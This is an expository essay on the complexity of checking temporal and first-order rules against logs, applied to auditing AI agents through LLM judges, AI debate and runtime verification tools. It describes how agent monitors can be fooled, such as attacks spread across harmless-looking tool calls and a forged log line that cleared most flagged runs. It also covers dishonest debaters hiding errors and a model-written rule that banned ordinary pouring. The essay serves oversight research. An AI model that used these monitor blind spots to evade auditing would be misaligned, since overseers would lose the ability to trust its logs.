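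Reading a trace backwards is awkward if it is still growing. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (Kuhtz and Finkbeiner, 2012) also covers operators that look back, such as "since", the mirror image of "until". With these, a program can read forwards and check at each deletion whether an approval came before it, storing one bit for each part of the formula. These operators can also make some rules exponentially shorter.

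Kuhtz and Finkbeiner proved that the problem is in NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input length. Bundala and Ouaknine (2013), in *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking*, extended this to metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds deadlines such as "a scan within an hour". They also found that the problem becomes P-complete if formulas may use "exactly one of φ and ψ", so the work probably can't be divided efficiently among many processors. Writing "exactly one" with "and", "or" and "not" mentions φ and ψ twice each, so 20 nested uses would produce about a million copies of the innermost formula. The operator makes little difference on a single processor, which still needs only one step per entry for each use.

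In 1968 Hans Kamp proved that LTL can express every property of strings that first-order rules about order and labels can express. Yet checking a first-order rule needs a tower of exponentials, while checking the LTL rule takes only 20 steps per entry. The extra time comes from translating first-order rules into LTL. If a program could do this in elementary time, first-order rules could also be checked in elementary time, which Frick and Grohe ruled out under their assumption. An engineer who writes the rule directly in LTL avoids the translation.

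### One trace or every run

Engineers also use LTL to check a program before it runs, by asking whether a formula is true on every possible run. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis took this problem as their precedent, and it is much harder than checking one trace. Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues (2008), in *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL*, cite Sistla and Clarke's 1985 result that the problem is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on the temporal operators used. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017) shows that it is PSPACE-complete even for formulas with a single label.

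Labelling fails because a program branches. After a download, it might scan the file on one run and execute it on another. In the state just after the download, "¬run U scan" is true for one future and false for the other, so the state has no single correct label. The algorithm that Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli published in 1985 keeps track of every combination of true and false parts that a future could produce. With 20 parts there are up to $2^{20}$ combinations for each state. A program with a million states then takes 17 minutes, where a trace with a million entries takes a fiftieth of a second. (Real programs often have far more than a million states, since every extra bit of memory can double the number.)

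A program that writes v bits, choosing each freely, needs only about 2v states but has $2^v$ runs, one for each setting of v true-or-false variables. An LTL formula can express the clauses of a 3-SAT formula using the "next" operator X, with three nested X operators referring to the fourth bit, for example. Deciding whether some run satisfies the clauses is therefore NP-hard. On a single trace, the bits are already fixed, so the checker only has to read them.

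### Identifiers that rules can compare

Strings are easy to check because their labels come from a fixed list. Real logs also contain names and numbers, such as the actor and object in the company's log, and useful rules compare them. A log of 1,000 agents could have a separate label for each agent, but a rule that refers to "the same agent" would then need an "or" over 1,000 cases, so the rule would grow with the log.

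If rules can compare identifiers directly, a log can encode any graph. Let it begin with a "joined" entry for each agent, followed by entries of the form "u messaged v", with one message in each direction for every line of the graph. Write From(e, x) if the sender of message e is the agent who joined at entry x, and To(e, x) if it is the recipient. The rule

$$\exists x_1\cdots\exists x_k\bigwedge_{1\le i<j\le k}\exists e\,\big(\text{From}(e,x_i)\wedge\text{To}(e,x_j)\big)$$

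is the earlier clique query with messages in place of payments, so checking such rules is W[1]-hard. Any other first-order rule about graphs translates in the same way. Each "a line joins x and y" becomes "some message goes from x to y", and the original variables range over the "joined" entries. First-order model checking on logs with identifiers is therefore AW[\*]-complete, as it is on arbitrary graphs.

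Even identifiers that occur only twice are enough. Suppose the company keeps a separate log for each agent and joins them end to end, with a "start" entry before each one. Every message has its own number, which occurs once in the sender's part and once in the recipient's. Here is such a log for four agents:

| Part | Message numbers |
|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 2 |
| Bob | 1, 3 |
| Cat | 2, 3, 4 |
| Dan | 4 |

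Ann, Bob and Cat form a triangle because each pair shares a number. A rule can test whether two agents exchanged a message by checking for two entries with the same number, one in each agent's part. An entry is in Ann's part if it comes after Ann's "start" with no other "start" in between.

Without the order, this log would be a graph with at most one line at each point, and it could be checked in linear time by Seese's theorem. Without the numbers, it would be a string that an automaton could check in one pass. Because it has both, a log of 1,000,000 entries can encode any graph on 1,000 points, using 1,000 "start" entries and two entries for each of up to 499,500 lines. Trying every set of ten agents in such a log would take about 8 million years.

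The exact limit of tractability has been known for longer for ordered data of this kind than for graphs in general. It depends on twin-width, which we define by merging the points of a graph into groups, two groups at a time, and counting for each group the other groups to which it has some but not all of the possible lines. The twin-width is the largest such count when we choose the merges to keep that largest count as small as possible. In ordered graphs, a merge also has to respect the order in a similar sense. *Merge-width and First-Order Model Checking* (2025) reports that, under the usual assumptions, first-order model checking is fixed-parameter tractable on a class of ordered graphs that is closed under deleting points exactly when the class has bounded twin-width. Logs with arbitrary pairs of matching numbers have unbounded twin-width.

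### Temporal rules about values and several traces

LTL can compare values too if it has registers. A formula can store the value of the current entry in a register x and compare it with the value of a later entry:

$$G\,\big(\text{download}\rightarrow\text{store file in }x\text{, then }F(\text{scan}\wedge\text{file}=x)\big)$$

This requires every download to be followed by a scan of the same file. Each part of a formula now depends on the current entry and on the contents of the registers. On a trace of n entries, each register can hold at most n different values, so with r registers the table for one part has up to $n^{r+1}$ rows. The number of registers now plays the role of the width. On a trace of a million entries, adding a second register raises the maximum from $10^{12}$ rows to $10^{18}$.

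Feng, Lohrey and Quaas (2014), in *Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words*, determined the complexity of checking a formula on a single trace whose entries carry whole numbers that may rise and fall, like prices or sensor readings. MTL has no registers, but its "until" can limit the difference between the values at its two ends. Checking an MTL formula on such a trace is P-complete, so it still takes polynomial time but is probably no longer easy to split among processors. For TPTL, which allows any number of registers, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

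Registers also make it possible to encode the clique problem again. If the "joined" entries in a log come before the messages, a formula can store k agents in k registers as it moves forwards, and then require a message between every two of them. Checking a formula of LTL with registers on a single trace is therefore W[1]-hard, with the length of the formula as the parameter.

Some rules compare whole traces with one another. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) gives an example from a conference management system that showed authors a table of their submissions. Two papers were both listed as "pending", but the session column read "not yet assigned" for one, as it did for accepted papers, and was empty for the other, as it was for rejected papers. The system had leaked the decisions, and the leak can be detected only by comparing rows that should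 have looked the same.

HyperLTL expresses such rules by putting the quantifiers "some trace" and "every trace" in front of an LTL formula. "Any two runs with the same inputs have the same outputs" begins with two quantifiers, so a checker has to compare pairs of traces. With 1,000 traces of 1,000 entries each, that takes about half a billion steps for each part of the formula. A third quantifier raises this to about $10^{12}$. The number of trace quantifiers is in the exponent, as the number of nested loops was for first-order rules, and the complexity results also match. For a log stored as a tree, which keeps common beginnings only once, Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner proved that checking a fixed HyperLTL formula takes only logarithmic memory, while the combined complexity is PSPACE-complete. Checking all runs of a program is again far harder, and no elementary function bounds the time it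 takes.

A further extension has quantifiers over sets of traces. It can express common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No algorithm can check such rules for programs in general. An algorithm exists for tree-shaped logs, but *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde, 2026) shows that some fixed rules have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. Even the data complexity is high for these rules, so keeping the specification short and fixed is not enough to make checking fast. Checking takes polynomial time again if a rule has to build its sets step by step, as fixpoint logic does with the table of tainted objects. Common knowledge can be written this way, with a set that starts with the actual run and repeatedly adds every run that somebody could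 not tell apart from one already in it.

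## Checking rules against a long AI output

Suppose a company audits the work of one AI agent from a log of 10,000 events, each with a time, an actor, an action and a file. The company has four rules, each one sentence long. A computer that runs a billion steps a second can check the easiest rule in 10 microseconds, but it can take 26 years to check the hardest.

### Four rules for one log

1. Nobody may switch off the backups: $\forall x\,\neg\,\text{BackupsOff}(x)$.
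2. Every deletion follows an approval of that file: $\forall x\,(\text{Delete}(x)\rightarrow\exists y\,(\text{Approve}(y)\wedge\text{Before}(y,x)\wedge\text{SameFile}(x,y)))$.
3. No two events form a suspicious pair: $\neg\exists x\,\exists y\,\text{SuspiciousPair}(x,y)$.
4. No k events form a suspicious group: $\neg\exists x_1\cdots\exists x_k\,\text{SuspiciousGroup}(x_1,\ldots,x_k)$.

Checking the ban on switching off backups takes one pass over the log. *Agentproof* (2026), a tool for checking agent workflows, turns bans like this into automata that need one table lookup per event.

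A program can check the deletion rule by reading the log once, keeping a list of the files approved so far, and looking up each deleted file in that list. Two nested loops would instead compare up to 100 million pairs.

For now, we assume that a computer can test any one pair or group in a single step but has no other information about what "suspicious" means. It then has to test every pair or group, because any one it skips could be the suspicious one.

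| Rule | Method | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned action | One pass | 10,000 | 10 microseconds |
| Deletion after approval | One pass with a list of approved files | About 10,000 | About 10 microseconds |
| Suspicious pairs | Every pair | 50 million | 0.05 seconds |
| Suspicious groups of 3 | Every triple | 167 billion | 3 minutes |
| Suspicious groups of 4 | Every set of 4 | 416 trillion | 5 days |
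| Suspicious groups of 5 | Every set of 5 | $8\cdot10^{17}$ | 26 years |

A precise definition of "suspicious" can make the check much faster. If a pair of events is suspicious when an agent reads a customer file and then sends a message outside within an hour, the program can check the log in one pass, storing only each agent's latest read. If a group of k events is suspicious when every two of them are linked, the search is the clique problem, so probably no algorithm can keep k out of the exponent of the running time on every log. The search is still fast if each event is linked to only a few others.

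### When a language model judges each combination

Often nobody can write down what "suspicious" means. Exporting a client list and then emailing a personal account may be a leak or an employee's ordinary work, depending on what the messages say. The company can ask a language model to judge, and then the price of a judgement matters more than the speed of the computer. At an assumed $0.001 per judgement, the prices are:

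| What the model judges | Judgements | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Every event | 10,000 | $10 |
| Every pair | 50 million | $50,000 |
| Every triple | 167 billion | $167 million |
| Every set of four | 416 trillion | $416 billion |

At 1,000 judgements a second, the pairs would take 14 hours and the triples more than five years.

In database research, a semantic join is a search for pairs of rows that fit a plain-language condition. *Featurized-Decomposition Join* (2025) notes that an exact answer requires a model call for every pair.

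The company saves most by asking the model about fewer events at a time. If a group is suspicious exactly when every two of its events are linked, the model only has to judge pairs, which costs $50,000 whatever k is. An ordinary program can then search the stored answers for suspicious groups. If whether a group is suspicious depends only on the types of its events, such as "reads customer data" or "sends data outside", the model can label single events for $10.

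Labels are not always enough. For the deletion rule, an approval might read "fine, clear out the old drafts", and a model would have to judge which deletions it covers. Checking 200 approvals against 300 deletions would take at most 60,000 judgements and cost at most $60.

Repetition in the log can also reduce the cost. *SEMA-SQL* (2026) describes a system that removes duplicate values before it calls the model. If the 10,000 events contain only 300 different commands, and the rule depends only on the commands, the model has to judge 90,000 ordered pairs, which costs $90.

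The same system puts many rows into one call. With batches of 20 events, the company needs about 125,000 calls instead of 50 million, but each call is longer. *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently* (2025) explains that model providers charge for the text a model reads and writes. Counting repeats, the model reads about 5 million events in batches of 20, compared with 100 million at one pair per call. The price falls from $50,000 to roughly $2,500, though it still quadruples when the log doubles in length.

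### Filtering before judging

A cheap filter can reduce the price further by sending the model only the pairs that look promising. It might compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the filter keeps 1 percent of the pairs, the model's judgements cost $500.

*Featurized-Decomposition Join* lets the user set a target for recall, the share of true matches that the search finds, and an allowed probability of missing that target. Suppose these are 95 percent and 5 percent. On a log with 100 suspicious pairs, the search can miss five and still meet the target, and those five could all be of the same unusual kind. An auditor who only wants to know whether anyone broke the rule needs just one of the 100. If the log has only one suspicious pair, missing it means a recall of zero, so the guarantee still allows a 5 percent chance of a clean report on a log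 that breaks the rule.

Random sampling is much worse at finding rare violations. If only one pair is bad, a sample of a million pairs costs $1,000 and has a 2 percent chance of including it.

These guarantees also depend on the accuracy of the model's labels. *PROBE* (2026), which describes learned filters that use little computation to find rare matches, treats the model's labels on every candidate as the full answer but does not assume that they are correct. Even a perfect filter would therefore reproduce the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly labels one harmless pair in 10,000 as suspicious, running it on all pairs produces 5,000 false alarms.

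Filtering events individually is riskier when a rule concerns groups of events. If the company keeps only the 100 events that look most suspicious, judging every triple of them costs $162, compared with $167 million for the whole log. But it misses any group whose members look harmless separately. STAC, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, consists of such cases. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) attributes STAC's attack success rate of over 90 percent to violations that build up over a chain of individually harmless calls.

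The company could simply give a model the whole log and the rule. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested this on artificial logs. The models had to decide whether a log contained some event A with some event B after it, at a gap of 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10, and their accuracy fell almost to chance. The largest models handled this pattern well, but with a more complex formula their accuracy also fell as the gap grew.

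Alamdari and colleagues used a model to label each event in logs from agents in three simulated environments, then used a program to check an LTL formula on the labels. Even small models used this way found violations more accurately than the largest models did when they judged the whole log. The study's models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and current models may do better, but a model's verdict on a whole log still gives no assurance that it checked every pair.

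### Rules that ask for something and rules that ban it

The AI can help with a check by naming the evidence. Suppose a release needs approvals from ten people, no two of whom have ever worked on the same project. Finding such people in a long log can be as hard as finding a clique. If the AI names them, a checker needs ten lookups to confirm the approvals and 45 to confirm the pairs. For k people, the number of lookups grows like k² and hardly depends on the length of the log. Even if a model had to judge each lookup, the check would cost less than six cents.

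If a rule bans suspicious groups, the AI can't prove that the log contains none by pointing to k events. Whether a short proof of another kind always exists depends on whether NP equals coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can verify in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ. If they do, some true statements of the form "no k of these events are all linked" have no polynomial-length proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

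That argument requires k to grow with the length of the log. For a fixed k, a list of all groups with a verdict on each is a proof of polynomial length, but for k = 5 the list has $8\cdot10^{17}$ lines.

Shorter proofs exist in some cases. To show that no three events are all linked, the AI can supply a table that gives, for every two events, the number of events linked to both. The checker confirms that this number is zero for every linked pair. It must also confirm that the table is correct, meaning that it equals the table of links multiplied by itself. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast test for this in the 1970s. The checker multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong table passes with probability at most one half, so 20 repetitions reduce the chance of error to less than one in a million. They take about six billion steps,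 or six seconds, compared with about three minutes for trying every triple.

Many safety rules are bans, including all four of the company's rules if we read the deletion rule as "no deletion without an earlier approval". A ban is easy to check when one pass over the log shows whether it was broken. The ban on suspicious groups is harder to check, because a full search takes a lot of computation and a partial search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no such group exists.

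Violations of a ban have short evidence, because anyone who finds a suspicious group of k events can list them. The company could pay or train a second AI to look for such groups. The method of Alamdari and colleagues also produces evidence with each verdict by listing the steps at which an event changed what the formula still required.

### Debate between two AIs

Some rules have no short evidence for either answer. For the earlier rule about revoked approvals, a complete proof may have to include a replacement for every possible revocation.

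In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI on tasks that are too long to check in full. Their analysis put no limit on the AIs' computing time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, gave a version in which an honest AI needs little more time than the check itself:

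1. The claimant carries out the whole check and writes down every step.
2. The objector accepts the result or points to one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If the claimant's result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest objector can find it by repeating the computation. If every step is right, the objector has no error to identify. The judge can question a separate copy of the claimant that has not seen the objection, so that the claimant cannot change its answers in response.

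For suspicious triples, the claimant's record has 167 billion lines. The objector needs 38 bits to name one line, and the judge then makes one judgement, which costs $0.001.

Another version needs no separate copies. The claimant describes the state of the computation at its midpoint, and the objector chooses the half that contains the mistake. They repeat this on that half until one step is left, which takes about 38 rounds for the triples.

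Debate reduces the judge's work, but both AIs still have to search all the triples and predict the judge's verdict on each one. If each prediction costs as much as a judgement, the search still costs $167 million per AI. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only the questions put to human judges, which are the scarce resource during training. After training, their system consults no humans and accepts the claimant's answer unless the objector finds a flaw.

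For alternating rules, the debate can follow the earlier game between claimant and objector, and the judge only looks up the single fact where the game ends. The two AIs can also debate the formula as a circuit, with "or" gates for each "some" and "and" gates for each "every". For q nested quantifiers, the circuit has about $n^q$ gates, multiplied by a factor that depends on the formula's length.

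The judge has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for a circuit with s gates, $\log_2 s+3$ bits are enough. On a log of 10,000 entries, the revocation rule has five quantifiers and a circuit of somewhat more than $10^{20}$ gates, so the judge reads about 75 bits. One more quantifier adds about 13 bits for the judge but multiplies the work of a full search by 10,000. (The proof assumes AIs with unlimited computing power, which can always find the best move.)

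### What debate assumes

Human judgements vary, and a ban on groups is very sensitive to this. If a judge calls a harmless triple suspicious once in a trillion times, the chance of at least one false alarm over 167 billion triples is still 15 percent. The 2023 protocol for uncertain judges measures this sensitivity with a number K, such that changing every answer's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by at most Kδ. The protocol then needs a number of judgements proportional to K². For the ban on suspicious triples, K is about 167 billion when judges are almost certain, so the bound is far larger than the number of judgements needed to check every triple once. The protocol is useful for questions whose answer depends only weakly on each judgement.

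A dishonest claimant can also hide a mistake by breaking an easy question into many hard ones. The objector may know that one of the answers is wrong without being able to tell which one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. This problem doesn't arise in the 2023 protocol because the claimant has to write out every step, but that makes the record very long.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to solve the problem without a full record. The claimant splits its claim into parts, and the objector gives each part a probability of being true. The claimant then has to choose a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If neither side can find a hidden mistake, the claimant can't show that the objector's doubts are unreasonable, and it loses. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the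 main theorem.

The method also constrains honest claimants. Their arguments must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the probability of the whole. Suppose a claimant splits "no triple is suspicious" into 1,000 claims about separate batches of triples. If the objector gives each claim a probability of 99.9 percent and treats them as independent, the whole has a probability of only 37 percent. A claimant defending a true ban may therefore lose the debate. The main theorem also covers only questions for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a judge could check with enough time, and large bans may not have such proofs.

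In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object more generally that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. Their alternative uses a single AI and a judge who makes random spot checks. It works if changing up to a fraction ε of the judgements doesn't change the final answer, and one version needs only about 1/ε judgements.

The question "Do most deletions have a valid approval?" usually meets this condition, but "Is there no suspicious triple?" does not, because changing one judgement can reverse the answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-AI method of this kind works for every computation, since some answers depend on every judgement being right. The company could relax its rule to "fewer than one triple in a thousand is suspicious", but that would allow about 167 million suspicious triples.

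### Rule checks on recorded agent traces

Since 2025, researchers have built many systems that check agents' actions against formal rules. Most of the rules are simple. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of an event that triggers the check, conditions joined by "and", and an action to take if they all hold. For example, the system asks the user to confirm when an agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a family member.

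Other systems can express rules about the past:

- Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use LTL with quantifiers over the values in a trace. One rule is that the agent must eventually close every file it opens.
- Kekatos and colleagues use a temporal logic with quantifiers and time limits. Their rule for destructive actions is almost the company's deletion rule, though its basic form accepts any earlier approval in the same trace.
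- Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a form of fixpoint logic. Their rules can follow secret or untrusted data through any number of steps, like the earlier table of tainted objects.

*VIGIL* (2026) describes a system that has a language model prepare the checks for each trace. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tests first-order rules about the past on simulated rescue and supply missions. These are the measured times:

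| Study | What was timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Testing a rule's conditions | 1.1 to 2.8 milliseconds |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Deciding on one action | Median under 1 millisecond |
| *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* | Checking one event | Microseconds |
| *VIGIL* | Online check of a trace | 0.27 seconds |
| *VIGIL* | Everything, including the model call | 4.38 seconds |

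These checks add little to an agent's running time, which averaged 25 seconds for the code-writing agents that Wang and colleagues tested. Blocking an action can add more time than the check itself, because the agent then tries something else. In one experiment by Palumbo and colleagues, running times rose by 35 to 104 percent.

These measurements leave open whether long logs can be checked quickly against complicated rules. The tasks in *AgentLTL* require between 2 and 50 tool calls, and the rescue missions in the multi-aspect study give 18 traces with 32 time points in total. Elkoussy and Perez check a quantifier by substituting every value into the formula. With 50 values, three nested quantifiers give 125,000 formulas, but with 10,000 values they give $10^{12}$. *VIGIL* reports that total time stays stable as traces grow, because the model reads only the tools, argument names and file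 types that occur in the trace, and this list soon stops growing. None of these timings covers a search for suspicious groups of k events.

A program that checks rules during a run, rather than auditing the finished log, can report a banned action at once, but it can't report that the agent never closed a file until the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only then. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) instead checks before each call whether the trace could still continue in a way that obeys the rules.

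### From plain language to a formula

People usually write rules in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into formal ones. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for a household robot. Given a requirement not to pour liquids in a way that leads to unsafe results, the model banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Another rule did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Newer models may translate better, but any translator has to guess what a vague requirement means. Palumbo and colleagues also translate policies with a language model, and state that this step carries no formal guarantee.

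Some requirements concern what a text means and have no clear pattern of events. Kekatos and colleagues tested their rules on R-Judge, a collection of safe and unsafe agent records. Many of the unsafe records involve privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice. The rules flagged 24 percent of the unsafe records and 16 percent of the safe ones. Checking such cases requires a model, at the prices given above.

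### Programs

Unlike a log of past actions, a program doesn't list what it will do. Suppose the AI's output is a 10,000-line program, and the company wants to know whether it ever deletes a customer file. Searching the text for a deletion command takes one pass. Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of check for code that an agent is about to run. But the program can delete a file through another function, or build the file's name while it runs.

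The rule has to hold on every possible run, which is much harder to check than a single trace. If programs have unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever perform a given action. The company can run the program and check the trace, but a clean trace covers only that run. For some programs, the AI can supply a formal proof that they never delete a customer file, and a computer can check it. Such a proof may be short, even though bans in general do not have short proofs.

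### Events missing from the log

The effect of an incomplete log depends on the rule. A suspicious pair that the auditor finds in a partial log is also in the full one, but a clean result is less reliable, because one of the two events may be missing. Under the deletion rule, a missing deletion record can hide a violation, and a missing approval record can make a proper deletion look like a violation.

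Kekatos and colleagues found that missing approvals are a serious problem in practice. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. In all 6,899 runs, the user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve what the agent proposes later. A rule that requires approval for risky actions therefore flags all of them. Five such rules flagged 70 percent of the successful attacks but also 29 percent of the harmless runs. In 52.5 percent of the runs in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. On records like these, the approval rules could distinguish permitted actions from others.

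More information in the log made the rules more precise. For bank transfers, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "flag every payment" with "flag every payment to an account that has not appeared in earlier account data". On harmless runs, false alarms fell from 44 to 24 percent, while detection of successful attacks fell only from 79 to 70 percent. But this rule uses the log to determine which accounts are known, so a single false line made to look like account data cleared 94 percent of the runs that the rule had flagged. The false line no longer worked when the rule accepted only answers to lookups that the agent had made.

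A company can make a log hard to alter. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes logs in which each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it. Deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain. The system rejected every altered log in its tests and added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. But hashes can't restore an event that nobody recorded. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if their system intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts it records are accurate.
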